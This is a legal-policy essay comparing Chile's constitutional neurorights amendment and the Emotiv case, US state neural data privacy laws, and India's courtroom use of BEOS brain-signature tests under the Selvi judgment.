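Law 21.383 added a paragraph to article 19, number 1, of the constitution, which protects life and physical and psychological integrity. In the official text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), the paragraph's first sentence requires science and technology to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second leaves the conditions for using technology on people to ordinary legislation, which must "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it".

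The paragraph is mainly an instruction to Congress. It bans no particular practice and does not mention consent. People can still use it in court, because anyone whose rights under article 19, number 1, are at stake can ask a court to restore them by filing a constitutional claim called a *recurso de protección*.

Five senators proposed the amendment in October 2020: Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti. Their motion, which appears in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), drew on the work of the Morningside Group, led by the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering. The group had called for new human rights, or "neurorights", including a right to mental privacy.

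The senators wrote that the technology was opening the way to exposing people's thoughts, desires, emotions and subconscious. They also feared that it could alter a person's identity or create gaps in memory, and described artificially increasing mental capacity as already achievable. As an example of reading neural activity, they cited a demonstration two months earlier by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, which had recorded signals from a pig as it ran around its pen. The demonstration showed that an implant could transmit recordings wirelessly, but not that anyone could decode a person's thoughts from them.

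Their first draft had two stricter provisions that Congress dropped. It applied to any "authority or individual", and it required consent before anyone used technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's integrity. But the draft did not mention information from the brain, so someone who decoded an existing recording could have argued that this did not disturb the person's integrity. The final text at least tells Congress to protect brain information.

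### Girardi's headset

Girardi himself brought the case against Emotiv. He had bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset, from the company's website and received it in March 2022. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) call the information its sensors collect "neurodata".

To record his brain data, Girardi had to open an account on Emotiv's cloud service and install its software, accepting the company's terms at both steps. Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud, and the free licence he chose did not allow him to export them.

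Girardi argued that this exposed him to risks including hacking, the sale of his data, its reuse for purposes he had not agreed to, and the linking of supposedly anonymous recordings back to him. He objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account, and said this violated his right under Chile's privacy law to have his data deleted.

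Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and had never asked to withdraw his consent, though he could have. It also said that his claim listed hypothetical risks that applied to any online service. Emotiv said it had anonymised the research data, and that they were therefore statistical data outside the scope of the privacy law.

The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled against Girardi in May 2023. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 9 August. It rejected Emotiv's argument about anonymised data because a separate law on scientific research requires a person's prior, express and informed consent. The court held that customers do not give that consent by accepting a product's terms, and that Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research.

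The court also held that the authorities should examine such technology before companies sell it, because it reaches something that used to be entirely private. It found violations of Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy, but granted him less than he had asked for.

| What Girardi requested | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Emotiv must change its privacy policies for brain data in Chile | No specific change; the authorities must ensure that data handling follows the law |
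| Emotiv must stop selling the Insight in Chile until it does so | No ban; the health and customs authorities must assess the headset |
| Emotiv must delete his brain data | Emotiv must delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset |

The order to assess the headset was awkward because the health authorities had already told the courts that it needed no authorisation. The customs service had said that the headset needed a customs certificate and that the service could find none. The court told the health and customs authorities to use their existing powers, but did not specify what a health regulator should look for in a headset that is not a medical device. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the ruling in connection with how far judges should defer to expert agencies.

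The judges did not find that Emotiv had decoded any of Girardi's thoughts, and their reasoning did not require such a finding. A person can therefore object to the storage and reuse of brain data without first proving that a decoder works. However, the court did not decide how the constitution applies to decoded content. Garcés Ramírez reports in *Protección de datos neuronales* that the ruling drew criticism for both its innovations and its omissions.

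### The missing statute and the delayed data law

The amendment relies on legislation for detail, some of which was meant to come from a separate neuroprotection bill covering neurorights, mental integrity and research on neurotechnology. The bill entered Congress in 2020, was still pending after the Emotiv ruling, and does not appear to have become law since.

Chile's general data protection law, number 21.719, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but that date has slipped. The agency that enforces the law should have been operating by 1 June that year. In August, Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency still did not exist and that associations of large companies wanted a delay.

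In November, Congress approved postponing the data protection law to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council so that it can set out how to apply the law before that date, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). When a Senate committee backed a delay in October, Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) described the proposal as leaving the law's substantive duties unchanged. Until the new law takes effect, people have to rely on the older privacy law that Girardi used.

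The list of sensitive data in the new law, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), includes health data, biometric data and a person's "biological profile". It does not name neural data, the usual legal term for information from measuring the nervous system. An EEG recording that reveals epilepsy is probably health data, and one that a company uses to recognise its customers is probably biometric data. It is less clear that the list covers an hour of brain activity recorded from a healthy person watching a film.

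Neural data can still be personal data, which the law defines as any information linked to an identified or identifiable person. A recording stored under a customer's account clearly qualifies. Anonymised data do not, but the anonymisation must be irreversible, and the test of whether someone is identifiable considers every means that could reasonably be used at the time of processing.

That test could become harder to pass as decoders improve. Removing the name from an EEG file may not make it anonymous to a company that can match it to another recording stored under the person's name. Better software could later turn a file that a laboratory released as anonymous back into personal data, although the law's requirement that anonymization be irreversible suggests that such a file was never anonymous.

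### A film recording used to decode language

The transfer study by Tang and Huth shows the kind of case these rules would have to address. Suppose a volunteer in Santiago watches silent films in an fMRI scanner for an hour as part of a vision study. Years later, someone uses the recordings to fit a language decoder to the volunteer, then applies it to a new scan to find out what story the volunteer was hearing. How well Chilean law would protect the volunteer depends on four questions. The answers below treat the new data law as if it were already in force.

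#### Does the law cover inferences as well as raw signals?

Chile's constitutional protection probably covers decoded sentences. The constitution refers to information that comes from brain activity, which describes a decoded sentence at least as well as a table of voxel values. The data law's definition of personal data is also broad enough to include a sentence attributed to a named person, even if the sentence is wrong, since the law gives people the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. In practice, the volunteer might have no independent record to prove an error.

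The data law also restricts automated profiling, which includes predicting a person's preferences, interests, reliability or behaviour. People can refuse to be subject to decisions based on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, express consent and decisions authorised by other laws. The rule would help the volunteer if an insurer used decoded sentences to refuse cover, but it applies to the insurer's decision, not to the decoding.

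In the transfer study, the software that linked the volunteer's brain to the decoder was a table of weights fitted to the film recordings. Anyone who kept the weights could delete the recordings and still decode a new scan of the volunteer. The weights describe one person's brain, so they should count as personal data if the holder can link them to that person. The order to delete everything stored from Girardi's use of the headset might also cover such weights, but no Chilean court appears to have decided this.

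#### Does it limit reuse for a new purpose?

Chile's rules are strongest on the reuse of data. In the Emotiv case, the Supreme Court held that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another without the person's knowledge and approval. The data law similarly bars uses that the person was not told about when the data were collected.

But the data law allows reuse without new consent if the new purpose is "compatible" with the original one, if it fits within a contract with the person, or if another law provides for it. A laboratory might argue that studying language is compatible with studying vision, since both are brain research. The volunteer could reply that agreeing to show how their brain responds to films does not mean agreeing to help others decode what they hear. The volunteer's argument seems stronger, because the new use reveals a different kind of information,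 but the law's text does not settle the question.

The volunteer might also be unable to have the film recordings deleted from a research collection, even after withdrawing consent. The law does not require deletion when the processing is necessary for scientific purposes or for research in the public interest.

The law may not apply to a laboratory abroad. It covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour there, and in some cases it applies through contracts or international law. Someone in another country who downloads a public fMRI dataset and fits a decoder to it might meet none of these conditions. Within Chile, publishing the recordings would not remove the protection, because the law still applies to personal data from public sources.

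#### Does it bind the state?

The data law expressly applies to public bodies, and the constitution binds them too. Congress dropped the draft's reference to authorities, but article 6 makes the whole constitution binding on state bodies as well as private individuals and organisations.

However, both texts leave room for laws letting the state use brain data. Under the constitutional paragraph, Congress sets the conditions for using technology on people, and the data law allows reuse for a new purpose when another law provides for it. A public body can also refuse to delete data it needs for its functions. If Congress let the police obtain the volunteer's film recordings, the volunteer would have to argue that the statute violated the constitution. The Emotiv ruling would be of limited help because it concerned a private company and a customer who had put on the headset voluntarily.

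#### Does it require consent at the time of decoding?

Neither Chile's constitutional amendment nor its data law has a separate rule for brain decoding. The data law defines consent as free, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it also recognises other grounds for using personal data, such as an organisation's legitimate interests. Whether neural data count as sensitive could therefore affect how easily someone can lawfully decode them without consent.

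The research law that the Supreme Court relied on comes closer, because it requires researchers to seek consent again whenever the terms or conditions of a study change, unless an ethics committee considers the changes minor. Moving from visual responses to language decoding would be hard to describe as minor, so researchers using the film recordings would have good reason to ask the volunteer again before fitting the decoder. The rule would not apply to an employer or investigator who used the decoder for something other than research.

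The volunteer could also refuse the new scan, but they might agree to it for a medical reason without knowing that anyone had the film recordings. A valid consent form could then cover each recording, even though neither form mentioned that combining the recordings could reveal language.

### Did Chile legislate too early?

Chilean scholars have disputed whether the amendment was necessary. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák discussed the question in an editorial on the reform. One argument against the amendment is that Chile already protected privacy, psychological integrity and personal data. The senators themselves pointed out that an earlier amendment had added personal data protection to the constitution.

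The Emotiv ruling partly supports this objection. The court relied partly on the existing right to privacy, and it answered Emotiv's argument about research mainly with an ordinary law that predated the amendment. It could probably have ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data on those grounds alone. The new paragraph did more to support the court's demand that the authorities examine the headset before sale, the least clearly defined part of the order.

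Another dispute is whether such protection belongs in the constitution or in ordinary law, a question López-Silva and Madrid raise in *On the convenience of including neurorights in the Constitution*. This amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of all deputies and senators, whereas Congress could update a statute more easily as decoders changed. The drafters left the details, including technical definitions, to later legislation, but until Congress passes it, judges have to decide case by case what "especially protect" means. Pino Pino (2024), in *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional*, also examines constitutional scholars' concerns about the paragraph.

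Critics can also argue that the law assumed abilities that research had not shown. When the senators wrote about exposing the subconscious, nobody had published a decoder like the one from Texas, and even now no EEG study described here has recovered accurate open text. A law that overestimates what decoders can do could burden harmless or useful devices. The Supreme Court called for official scrutiny before sale because the Insight records the brain's electrical activity, not because of evidence about what anyone could learn from its recordings. The same reasoning, applied widely, could delay communication aids for people who cannot speak.

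Defenders reply that protection should come before the ability it guards against. The senators argued that a laboratory discovery can quickly have worldwide consequences, and the Supreme Court held that the state should anticipate the effects of new technology. Later decoding research supports their case better than Neuralink's pig did. The transfer study appeared three years after the amendment, but its method could use brain recordings made long before, while people watched films. A law passed only after such a method appears cannot recall datasets that laboratories have already shared.

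This is a good reason to regulate the storage and reuse of brain recordings early, even if current decoders are poor, but a weaker reason to adopt a broad constitutional paragraph that leaves those rules to be written later. Chile amended its constitution in 2021, but five years later it still has no neuroprotection statute, and the agency meant to enforce its new data law is not yet operating.

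## Colorado's neural data law and later American statutes

American states have added a few lines about neural data to privacy laws that already had detailed rules, whereas Chile put brain activity in its constitution and left the detailed rules for later. Colorado was first, in April 2024, followed by California later that year, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. These laws mainly regulate businesses, and small differences in wording can decide whether they cover brain decoding.

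### What Colorado changed

The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 regulates how businesses handle consumers' personal data and has stricter rules for "sensitive data". The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data", including neural data, to the list of sensitive data. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help to process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

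A business generally needs opt-in consent before it collects or processes sensitive data, according to the law firm Benesch. The Council of State Governments says the business must also document the benefits, risks and safeguards in a data protection assessment.

It is less clear how large a business has to be before the law applies. Mathews (2025) reports in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* that the law covers any entity that processes neural data, whatever its revenue or number of customers. But the bill changed only the privacy act's definitions. The 2021 act covered businesses that handled the data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or 25,000 if they also made money from selling data. A start-up with 5,000 headset users would therefore appear to fall outside the law.

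The bill also left the act's exemptions in place. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) points out that the act does not protect employees or job applicants, so it does not cover workers whose employer uses headsets to track their attention or burnout. It also exempts data that state and local governments hold and use lawfully for non-commercial purposes. The legislature was mainly concerned with consumer devices, because health privacy laws already covered devices used in medical care.

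### Whether Colorado's law covers decoding

The bill's definition of biological data covers only data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". Lawyers disagree about whether this condition also applies to neural data.

Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, concludes that the law covers neural data only when it is used to identify people, as do Mathews and Alston & Bird. On this narrow reading, a company would need its customers' consent to log them in with EEG, but not to work out from the same EEG what they were looking at. Alston & Bird note that the law would also leave out attention tracking. Victory doubts that it would cover much, because companies do not typically use neural data to identify people. Researchers have built EEG login systems, but concerns about mental privacy are mostly about what a decoder can reveal about someone whose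 name the operator already knows.

Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* gives the broader reading, in which neural data is sensitive whatever its purpose. The definition of neural data does not mention identification, and the bill's opening declaration lists neural data separately from biological data as an addition to the sensitive category. The definition of biological data already mentions "neural properties, compositions, or activities", so on the narrow reading, the sentence adding neural data would change almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every sentence of a statute some effect.

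The bill's history offers some support for a narrow reading. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), written for the House Judiciary Committee, would have described biological data as data that "could be used" for identification, while the final text requires actual or intended use. However, the amendment also listed neural data separately, so the change does not show that legislators wanted the identification condition to apply to brain recordings.

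The broad reading fits the legislature's stated aims better, but the part of the bill that changes the law adds only "biological data" to the list of sensitive data. Morrison Foerster's *More States Propose Privacy Laws Safeguarding Neural Data* noted in March 2025 that the meaning of "for identification purposes" was still unclear, and no court appears to have settled it. A company that did not want to ask for consent would have a reasonable legal argument, though a cautious one would ask anyway.

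### How three other states define neural data

California's SB 1223 took effect in January 2025, Montana's SB 163 in October 2025, and the relevant part of Connecticut's SB 1295 in July 2026. The table compares their definitions with Colorado's.

| State | Nervous system | What the definition leaves out | Main limit on the law's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Nothing further | May apply only to data used for identification |
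| California | Central and peripheral | Data inferred from "nonneural information" | Stricter rules apply only when a business infers characteristics about a person |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | Physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate | May apply only to organisations that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | Central only | Nothing further, apart from the peripheral nervous system | Applies to businesses, not to the state |

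The difference between the central and peripheral nervous systems matters for consumer headsets because they pick up muscle activity as well as brain activity, as in the BrainPhone experiment. A company could argue that muscle signals fall outside Connecticut's definition because they do not come from the brain or spinal cord, and outside Montana's because they reflect movement. Victory points out that the two systems are so interlinked that separating their data may be impossible in practice.

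California's exclusion of inferred data applies only when a company infers something about a person's nervous system from other information, such as their typing speed. It does not mention inferences from neural data, such as a sentence decoded from an EEG recording. All four definitions cover information generated by measuring nervous system activity, which arguably includes decoded text.

#### California: a right to object

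California added neural data to the category of "sensitive personal information" in its consumer privacy act. According to *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for the Neurorights Foundation, people can ask a company to show them their neural data, delete it, correct it or limit its use, and can opt out of its sale. A company generally does not need their consent before collecting it.

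California's right to limit the use of neural data is also conditional. According to Victory, sensitive information gets extra protection only when a business collects or uses it to infer characteristics about a consumer. Merely storing raw EEG would not trigger this protection, but later using it to infer the wearer's mood would. Unlike Colorado's law, California's also covers employees' neural data, Mathews reports.

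#### Montana: strict rules for the wrong companies

Montana added neural data to its Genetic Information Privacy Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Neural Data Added to Montana’s Genetic Information Privacy Act*, an organisation needs separate express consent to collect, use or disclose the data, to transfer them to a third party, to use them for marketing, and to use them beyond the main purpose of its product. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls the act the most extensive of the state laws then in place.

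But the act still defines the organisations it regulates as those that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. A headset company that never handles DNA would seem to fall outside the act. Victory suggests that the legislature may have carried over the old definition by mistake. A court might try to apply the law more widely, but it would have to depart from the definition's plain wording.

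#### Connecticut: consent, with fewer gaps

Connecticut's law applies to any business that controls sensitive data about people in the state, however few customers it has (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). The business cannot sell sensitive data without consent, which must be a clear affirmative act that is freely given, specific and informed (Inside Privacy, *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*).

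Sources disagree on whether Connecticut's law always requires consent to process sensitive data. Risk Management Magazine says processing is also lawful without consent if it is "reasonably necessary", while Collins says the law requires consent. Collins is probably right, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes a Delaware rule that requires both consent and necessity, and notes that many of Delaware's changes resemble Connecticut's.

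### A decoder trained on a company's customers

Suppose a company sells an EEG headset with a meditation app and uses its customers' recordings to train a decoder that identifies which of several videos someone is watching. The decoder also works on people whose recordings were not used in training, and the company runs it on one of them. Assume that everyone lives in the same state and that the company is large enough for that state's law to apply.

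Connecticut requires a company to get customers' consent to collect their brain recordings, as does Colorado on the broad reading of its law. California requires the company to tell customers what it collects but not to get their consent first. Montana requires express consent if the company also handles genetic data.

Someone who lets a meditation app record their brain activity has not obviously agreed to help build a decoder. In Colorado, a company needs new consent for any use that is neither reasonably necessary for nor compatible with the purpose it gave customers. Connecticut has a similar rule. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, companies there have had to consider since July 2026 what their customers expect, their relationship with those customers, their safeguards and how closely the new purpose relates to the old one. Using the recordings to make the meditation app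 more accurate might pass this test, but using them to identify videos probably would not.

Customers in California would have weaker protection. The decoder learns general patterns from training, so the company could argue that it was not inferring characteristics about any of the customers whose recordings it used. Their right to limit the use of sensitive information might then not apply. They could still ask the company to delete the recordings, and the company could still use them only for purposes compatible with what it had told customers.

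A company could try to avoid state privacy laws by removing names from neural recordings, because those laws generally do not cover data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. Customers in Colorado would have a good counterargument, since the legislature found that neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link" it to someone. But a court might accept some recordings as de-identified if no other recording of the person was available for comparison.

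Deleting the recordings after training would not disable the decoder. A general decoder's weights reflect many people and may not reveal anything about any one of them, unlike the weights fitted to the Chilean volunteer. A customer's deletion request would therefore probably not cover the decoder, and none of the four definitions mentions trained models.

To decode the new person, the company has to record their brain activity, so it needs their consent in Connecticut, in Colorado on the broad reading, and in Montana if that state's law applies to the company. The earlier customers' consent cannot replace theirs. In California, a new person who knew about the decoding could ask the company to limit the use of their data, because the company would now be inferring something about them.

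Under the four laws, consent covers recording and using neural data, and none has a separate consent requirement for decoding. Someone who agreed to a broad purpose such as "analysing your brain activity" might have agreed to decoding without realising it. The risk is greater when a decoder needs no calibration data, because it could run on a recording the person made for meditation, without a calibration session that might have made them suspicious.

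The company could also license the decoder to someone the privacy laws do not cover. In Colorado, this could be an employer using it on its own workers or a public agency using it for an official purpose. The customers who supplied the training data would have no say in either case.

The table answers the four questions used earlier for Chile's law. The answers for Colorado assume the broad reading, and those for Montana assume that the organisation handles genetic data.

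| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover what a decoder infers from brain recordings? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Does it limit reuse? | Yes, incompatible uses need consent | Yes, uses must be compatible with what the company disclosed | Yes, uses beyond the main purpose need express consent | Yes, incompatible uses need consent |
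| Does it bind the state? | Generally not | No | Only public organisations that handle genetic data | No |
| Does decoding require consent? | Yes, as a use of sensitive data | No, but people can object | Yes, as a use of neural data | Yes, as a use of sensitive data |

These laws regulate reuse more precisely than Chile's constitution does, but unlike them, Chile's constitution also binds the state. In 2026, Vermont legislators considered a bill, H.791, that would have restricted how public agencies collect, use and disclose neural data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). The bill does not appear to have passed.

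### Laws passed in 2026

Vermont passed two other laws that mention neural data. One of them, Vermont Legislature's *No. 101* (2026), recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy", but legislators removed every enforceable duty from it, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The act mainly directs the state's AI advisory council to study the subject and report by 15 January 2027.

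The other Vermont law, S.71, does create duties, but only from 1 January 2028. It covers central nervous system data and applies to businesses that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 people. They need consent, and their use of the data must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it. Cooley sees a credible argument that training AI on a focus app's recordings to improve the app would meet this necessity test, but thinks that using them to train models for other companies would generally fail it.

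A company might try to get around this by naming a very broad purpose from the start, such as licensing recordings to AI developers. Cooley leaves open whether that would work. If it did, the requirement that a use be necessary would protect people only against uses for purposes the company had not listed.

Delaware's governor signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to get consent for neural data and to use it only in ways that are necessary and proportionate to the disclosed purpose. A company can sell sensitive data only if the customer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer has asked for. The law also treats inferences as sensitive if a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents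 and Businesses* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum reports that people have a right to see the inferences a company has drawn about them. Someone could use this right to find out that a company had decoded their recordings.

#### California's ban in the workplace

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1883, a law on workplace surveillance, on 30 September, along with three other laws on technology at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Its final text bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or infer anyone's emotional state, and makes no exception for employees who consent (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). This difference from the consumer laws is sensible, because people who fear losing their jobs may not feel free to refuse.

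The law also covers public employers, including state government, cities and public universities, but restricts them only in their dealings with employees. An employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would make this one effective in January 2027.

The law has several exceptions. It does not prohibit employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", so a haulage company might argue that it can use headsets to detect drowsy drivers. It also exempts some aircraft and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary. The ban covers only tools that use AI, so an employer that recorded raw EEG with ordinary software could argue that the collection was lawful. The rule against inferring emotions would not stop the employer from later decoding what a worker had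 been looking at.

#### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically regulates neural data. The main proposal is the MIND Act, which three Democratic senators announced in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and recommend rules, but it would not itself require consent to decoding. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that federal neural data legislation has been introduced but not enacted, and there is no sign that the MIND Act has passed since.

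The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a company decoding its customers' recordings after promising not to. But Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to apply the unfairness and deception tests case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. A separate proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would prevent states from passing stronger privacy protections, according to *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) by EPIC, an advocacy group that opposes the proposal.

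### Does neural data need its own law?

Daniel Solove, a law professor who specialises in privacy, argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that neural data laws are necessary but far from sufficient. His two main criticisms are that many definitions exclude the peripheral nervous system and that companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from data unrelated to neural recordings. He concludes that protecting the privacy of the mind would require radically changing how the law regulates personal data in general.

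The criticism of the definitions applies to Connecticut and Vermont but not to Colorado, California or Montana. Broadening the definitions to address it would also create a new problem. Victory points out that typing on a keyboard involves signals from the peripheral nervous system, so mouse movements could count as neural data under a broad enough definition.

The point about other data is stronger. Victory gives the example of a company that infers someone's emotions from their heart rate, breathing, sweating and speech. These inferences could be more revealing than a brain recording, yet California and Montana exclude many of them from their definitions. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly recommends protecting people from harmful inferences about their mental states, whatever data a company used.

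Solove's argument also fits the current evidence on decoding. A consumer headset cannot produce accurate text from someone's thoughts, but their messages and search history may state those thoughts in plain words. A law that protected only the headset recording would leave out the data that more easily reveals what the person was thinking.

Supporters of separate protection emphasise how little control people have over what a brain recording contains. Colorado's legislature found that people cannot choose which neural information to disclose and are unlikely to understand what others could decode from it, now or in the future. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored the bill, asked what someone could read from today's data "five years from now", according to Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*. Tang and Huth's use of brain recordings from film viewing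 to decode speech illustrates this concern.

Pulse and breathing are also largely involuntary, so lack of control does not by itself set brain data apart. Brain recordings differ more in how much they might eventually reveal. Researchers have already recovered the gist of a sentence from fMRI. Better software may extract more about stress from a pulse, but it is very unlikely to recover a sentence.

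Some supporters overstate what is possible now. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, write that consumer devices can infer "inner language" from scalp recordings. The EEG experiment on silently recalled sentences gives little support for this claim, even though it used laboratory equipment. The case for protecting stored EEG recordings depends more on what future decoders may recover from them.

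Another argument for narrow laws is political. Collins recommends that states protect only neural data, because all four early states considered and rejected protecting data inferred from other sensors. Neural data bills passed almost unanimously, whereas each kind of sensor data has companies that oppose regulating it. The American Medical Association also opposes including these inferences in the definition of neural data, because it considers them a distinct kind of data with their own regulatory needs.

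The 2026 laws suggest that states can do more than Collins expected without stretching that definition. Delaware protects neural data and separately restricts inferences that reveal sensitive categories. California's workplace law bans both collecting neural data and inferring emotions from any source. But Delaware's restriction on inferences covers only listed categories, such as health and immigration status, so it might not apply to a company that used someone's browsing history to work out what was on their mind.

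## Compelled brain tests in criminal justice

Police have more reason than most companies to decode the brain activity of an unwilling person, and American consumer privacy laws mostly do not apply to police. Suspects must rely on the rules of criminal procedure, above all the right not to give evidence against oneself. India has the longest record of how those rules work in practice, because its police have used an EEG test on suspects for nearly twenty years.

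### BEOS in Indian investigations

Champadi Raman Mukundan developed the test, which is called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS). A suspect wears EEG electrodes while an investigator reads out short statements, which the suspect does not have to answer. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, first-person statements of the prosecution's version of events ("I bought arsenic") alternate with neutral ones such as "The sky is blue". Software then looks for signs that the suspect remembers living through the event.

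The P300 test detects only recognition, but supporters of BEOS say that their test detects "experiential knowledge", which would distinguish someone who did something from someone who only heard about it. This is much harder to infer, and there is little evidence that BEOS can do it. *The Intersection of Neuroscience and Criminology* (Rajbhandari, Regmi and colleagues, 2024) cites an Indian study in which BEOS had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%, so it wrongly flagged 6% of the people it should have cleared. The paper also reports that specificity rose to 100% with a cut-off three standard deviations from the control group's scores.

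If the researchers calculated that cut-off from the same people they then cleared, the 100% was nearly guaranteed. In a normal distribution, only about one score in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. In a group of *n* people, no score can lie more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* sample standard deviations above the group's own average, which is 2.85 for a group of ten. A higher cut-off also misses more guilty people, so the test may not achieve both the 95% and the 100% at the same cut-off.

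A committee that the Indian government set up in 2008 found the technique inadequate, according to a New York Times article available in Russian as InoSMI's *Антиутопия близко* (2026). Stanford Law School's *Can A Machine Read Your Mind?* reports that a government panel of scientists advised ignoring BEOS altogether.

Indian courts have used results from BEOS, a brain-mapping test, in murder cases. Prosecutors accused Aditi Sharma, 24, of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. Reason's *Brain Scans Used to Convict Woman of Murder in India* reports that she agreed to take the test. A court convicted her in June 2008 and sentenced her to life in prison. Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) says she was free on bail a year later because the evidence against her was insufficient, but the decision did not mention the brain test. Another court convicted a Mumbai man of murder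 largely on brain-mapping evidence, and the Bombay High Court later acquitted him. BEOS has also helped suspects. Stanford Law School reports that two priests and a nun got bail in a murder case after their tests showed "no memory of the killing".

### What the Supreme Court decided in Selvi

In May 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, a group of appeals. They concerned the polygraph, narcoanalysis (questioning someone drugged with sodium pentothal) and the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, a P300-based EEG test related to BEOS.

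The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* sets out the case for compulsion. Defenders of the tests argued that they cause no bodily harm and that investigators would use the results only to guide their work, without presenting them at trial. They also argued that better fact-finding should lead to more acquittals as well as more prosecutions, and that the tests were a softer alternative to the beatings that Indian police were widely said to use. One of the rulings under appeal had added that an EEG test cannot force anyone to testify, because the suspect gives no verbal answer.

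The court rejected these arguments. It held that compulsory tests violate both the right to personal liberty in article 21 of the constitution and article 20(3), under which nobody accused of an offence can be compelled to be a witness against themselves. The ban protects witnesses as well as suspects, and applies "whether in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise" (quoted in Dissent, 2010, *Use of narco analysis, brain-mapping unconstitutional*). The judges named the older EEG test and not BEOS, but their reasoning does not depend on which brain signal the software measures.

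Voluntary tests remained lawful. The Indian government told the upper house of parliament that the court had ordered strict adherence to the National Human Rights Commission's 2000 guidelines (Rajya Sabha, 2010). The guidelines require the suspect's consent, which a magistrate must record, and access to a lawyer.

Even with consent, the results are not admissible as evidence by themselves. The court reasoned that people do not consciously control their responses during such a test. The same point applies to brain decoding.

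However, the court let prosecutors use anything police find with the help of a voluntary test. If a suspect's results lead officers to a buried knife, prosecutors can use the knife as evidence but not the results. Lokaneeta (2023) criticises this exception in *Police investigation and unethical "scientific interrogation"* because the evidence rule behind it has long been a source of abuse. The exception also gives police a reason to keep running tests whose results no court would accept.

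Lokaneeta, a political scientist, is surprised that the unreliability of narcoanalysis hardly seemed to bother the judges. Because they focused on compulsion, the ban in Selvi would apply even to a brain decoder that worked perfectly, whereas a ban based on poor accuracy would weaken as decoders improved. The drawback is that police remain free to offer suspects a test of unproven value.

### Testing since 2010

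Police have used that freedom widely. In late 2022 a senior officer in Karnataka, the state that lost the case, sent a circular to every police station asking investigators to use BEOS, according to South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022). The following year, officers there used a polygraph and BEOS in a gold theft case that had stalled for 18 months, and South First's *Karnataka cops finally solve 18-month-old gold theft case* (2023) credited the brain test with the breakthrough. A solved case is weak evidence of the test's accuracy, because the suspect may have talked out of fear of the machine.

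Estimates of the total number of cases range from hundreds, in the New York Times article, to more than 1,000, a figure that Rajbhandari and colleagues repeat from a paper Mukundan co-wrote. Rajbhandari and colleagues also report that police in Nepal first used BEOS in a murder investigation in early 2024. The test indicated that the suspect knew about the crime, a weaker finding than the "experiential knowledge" BEOS is supposed to detect.

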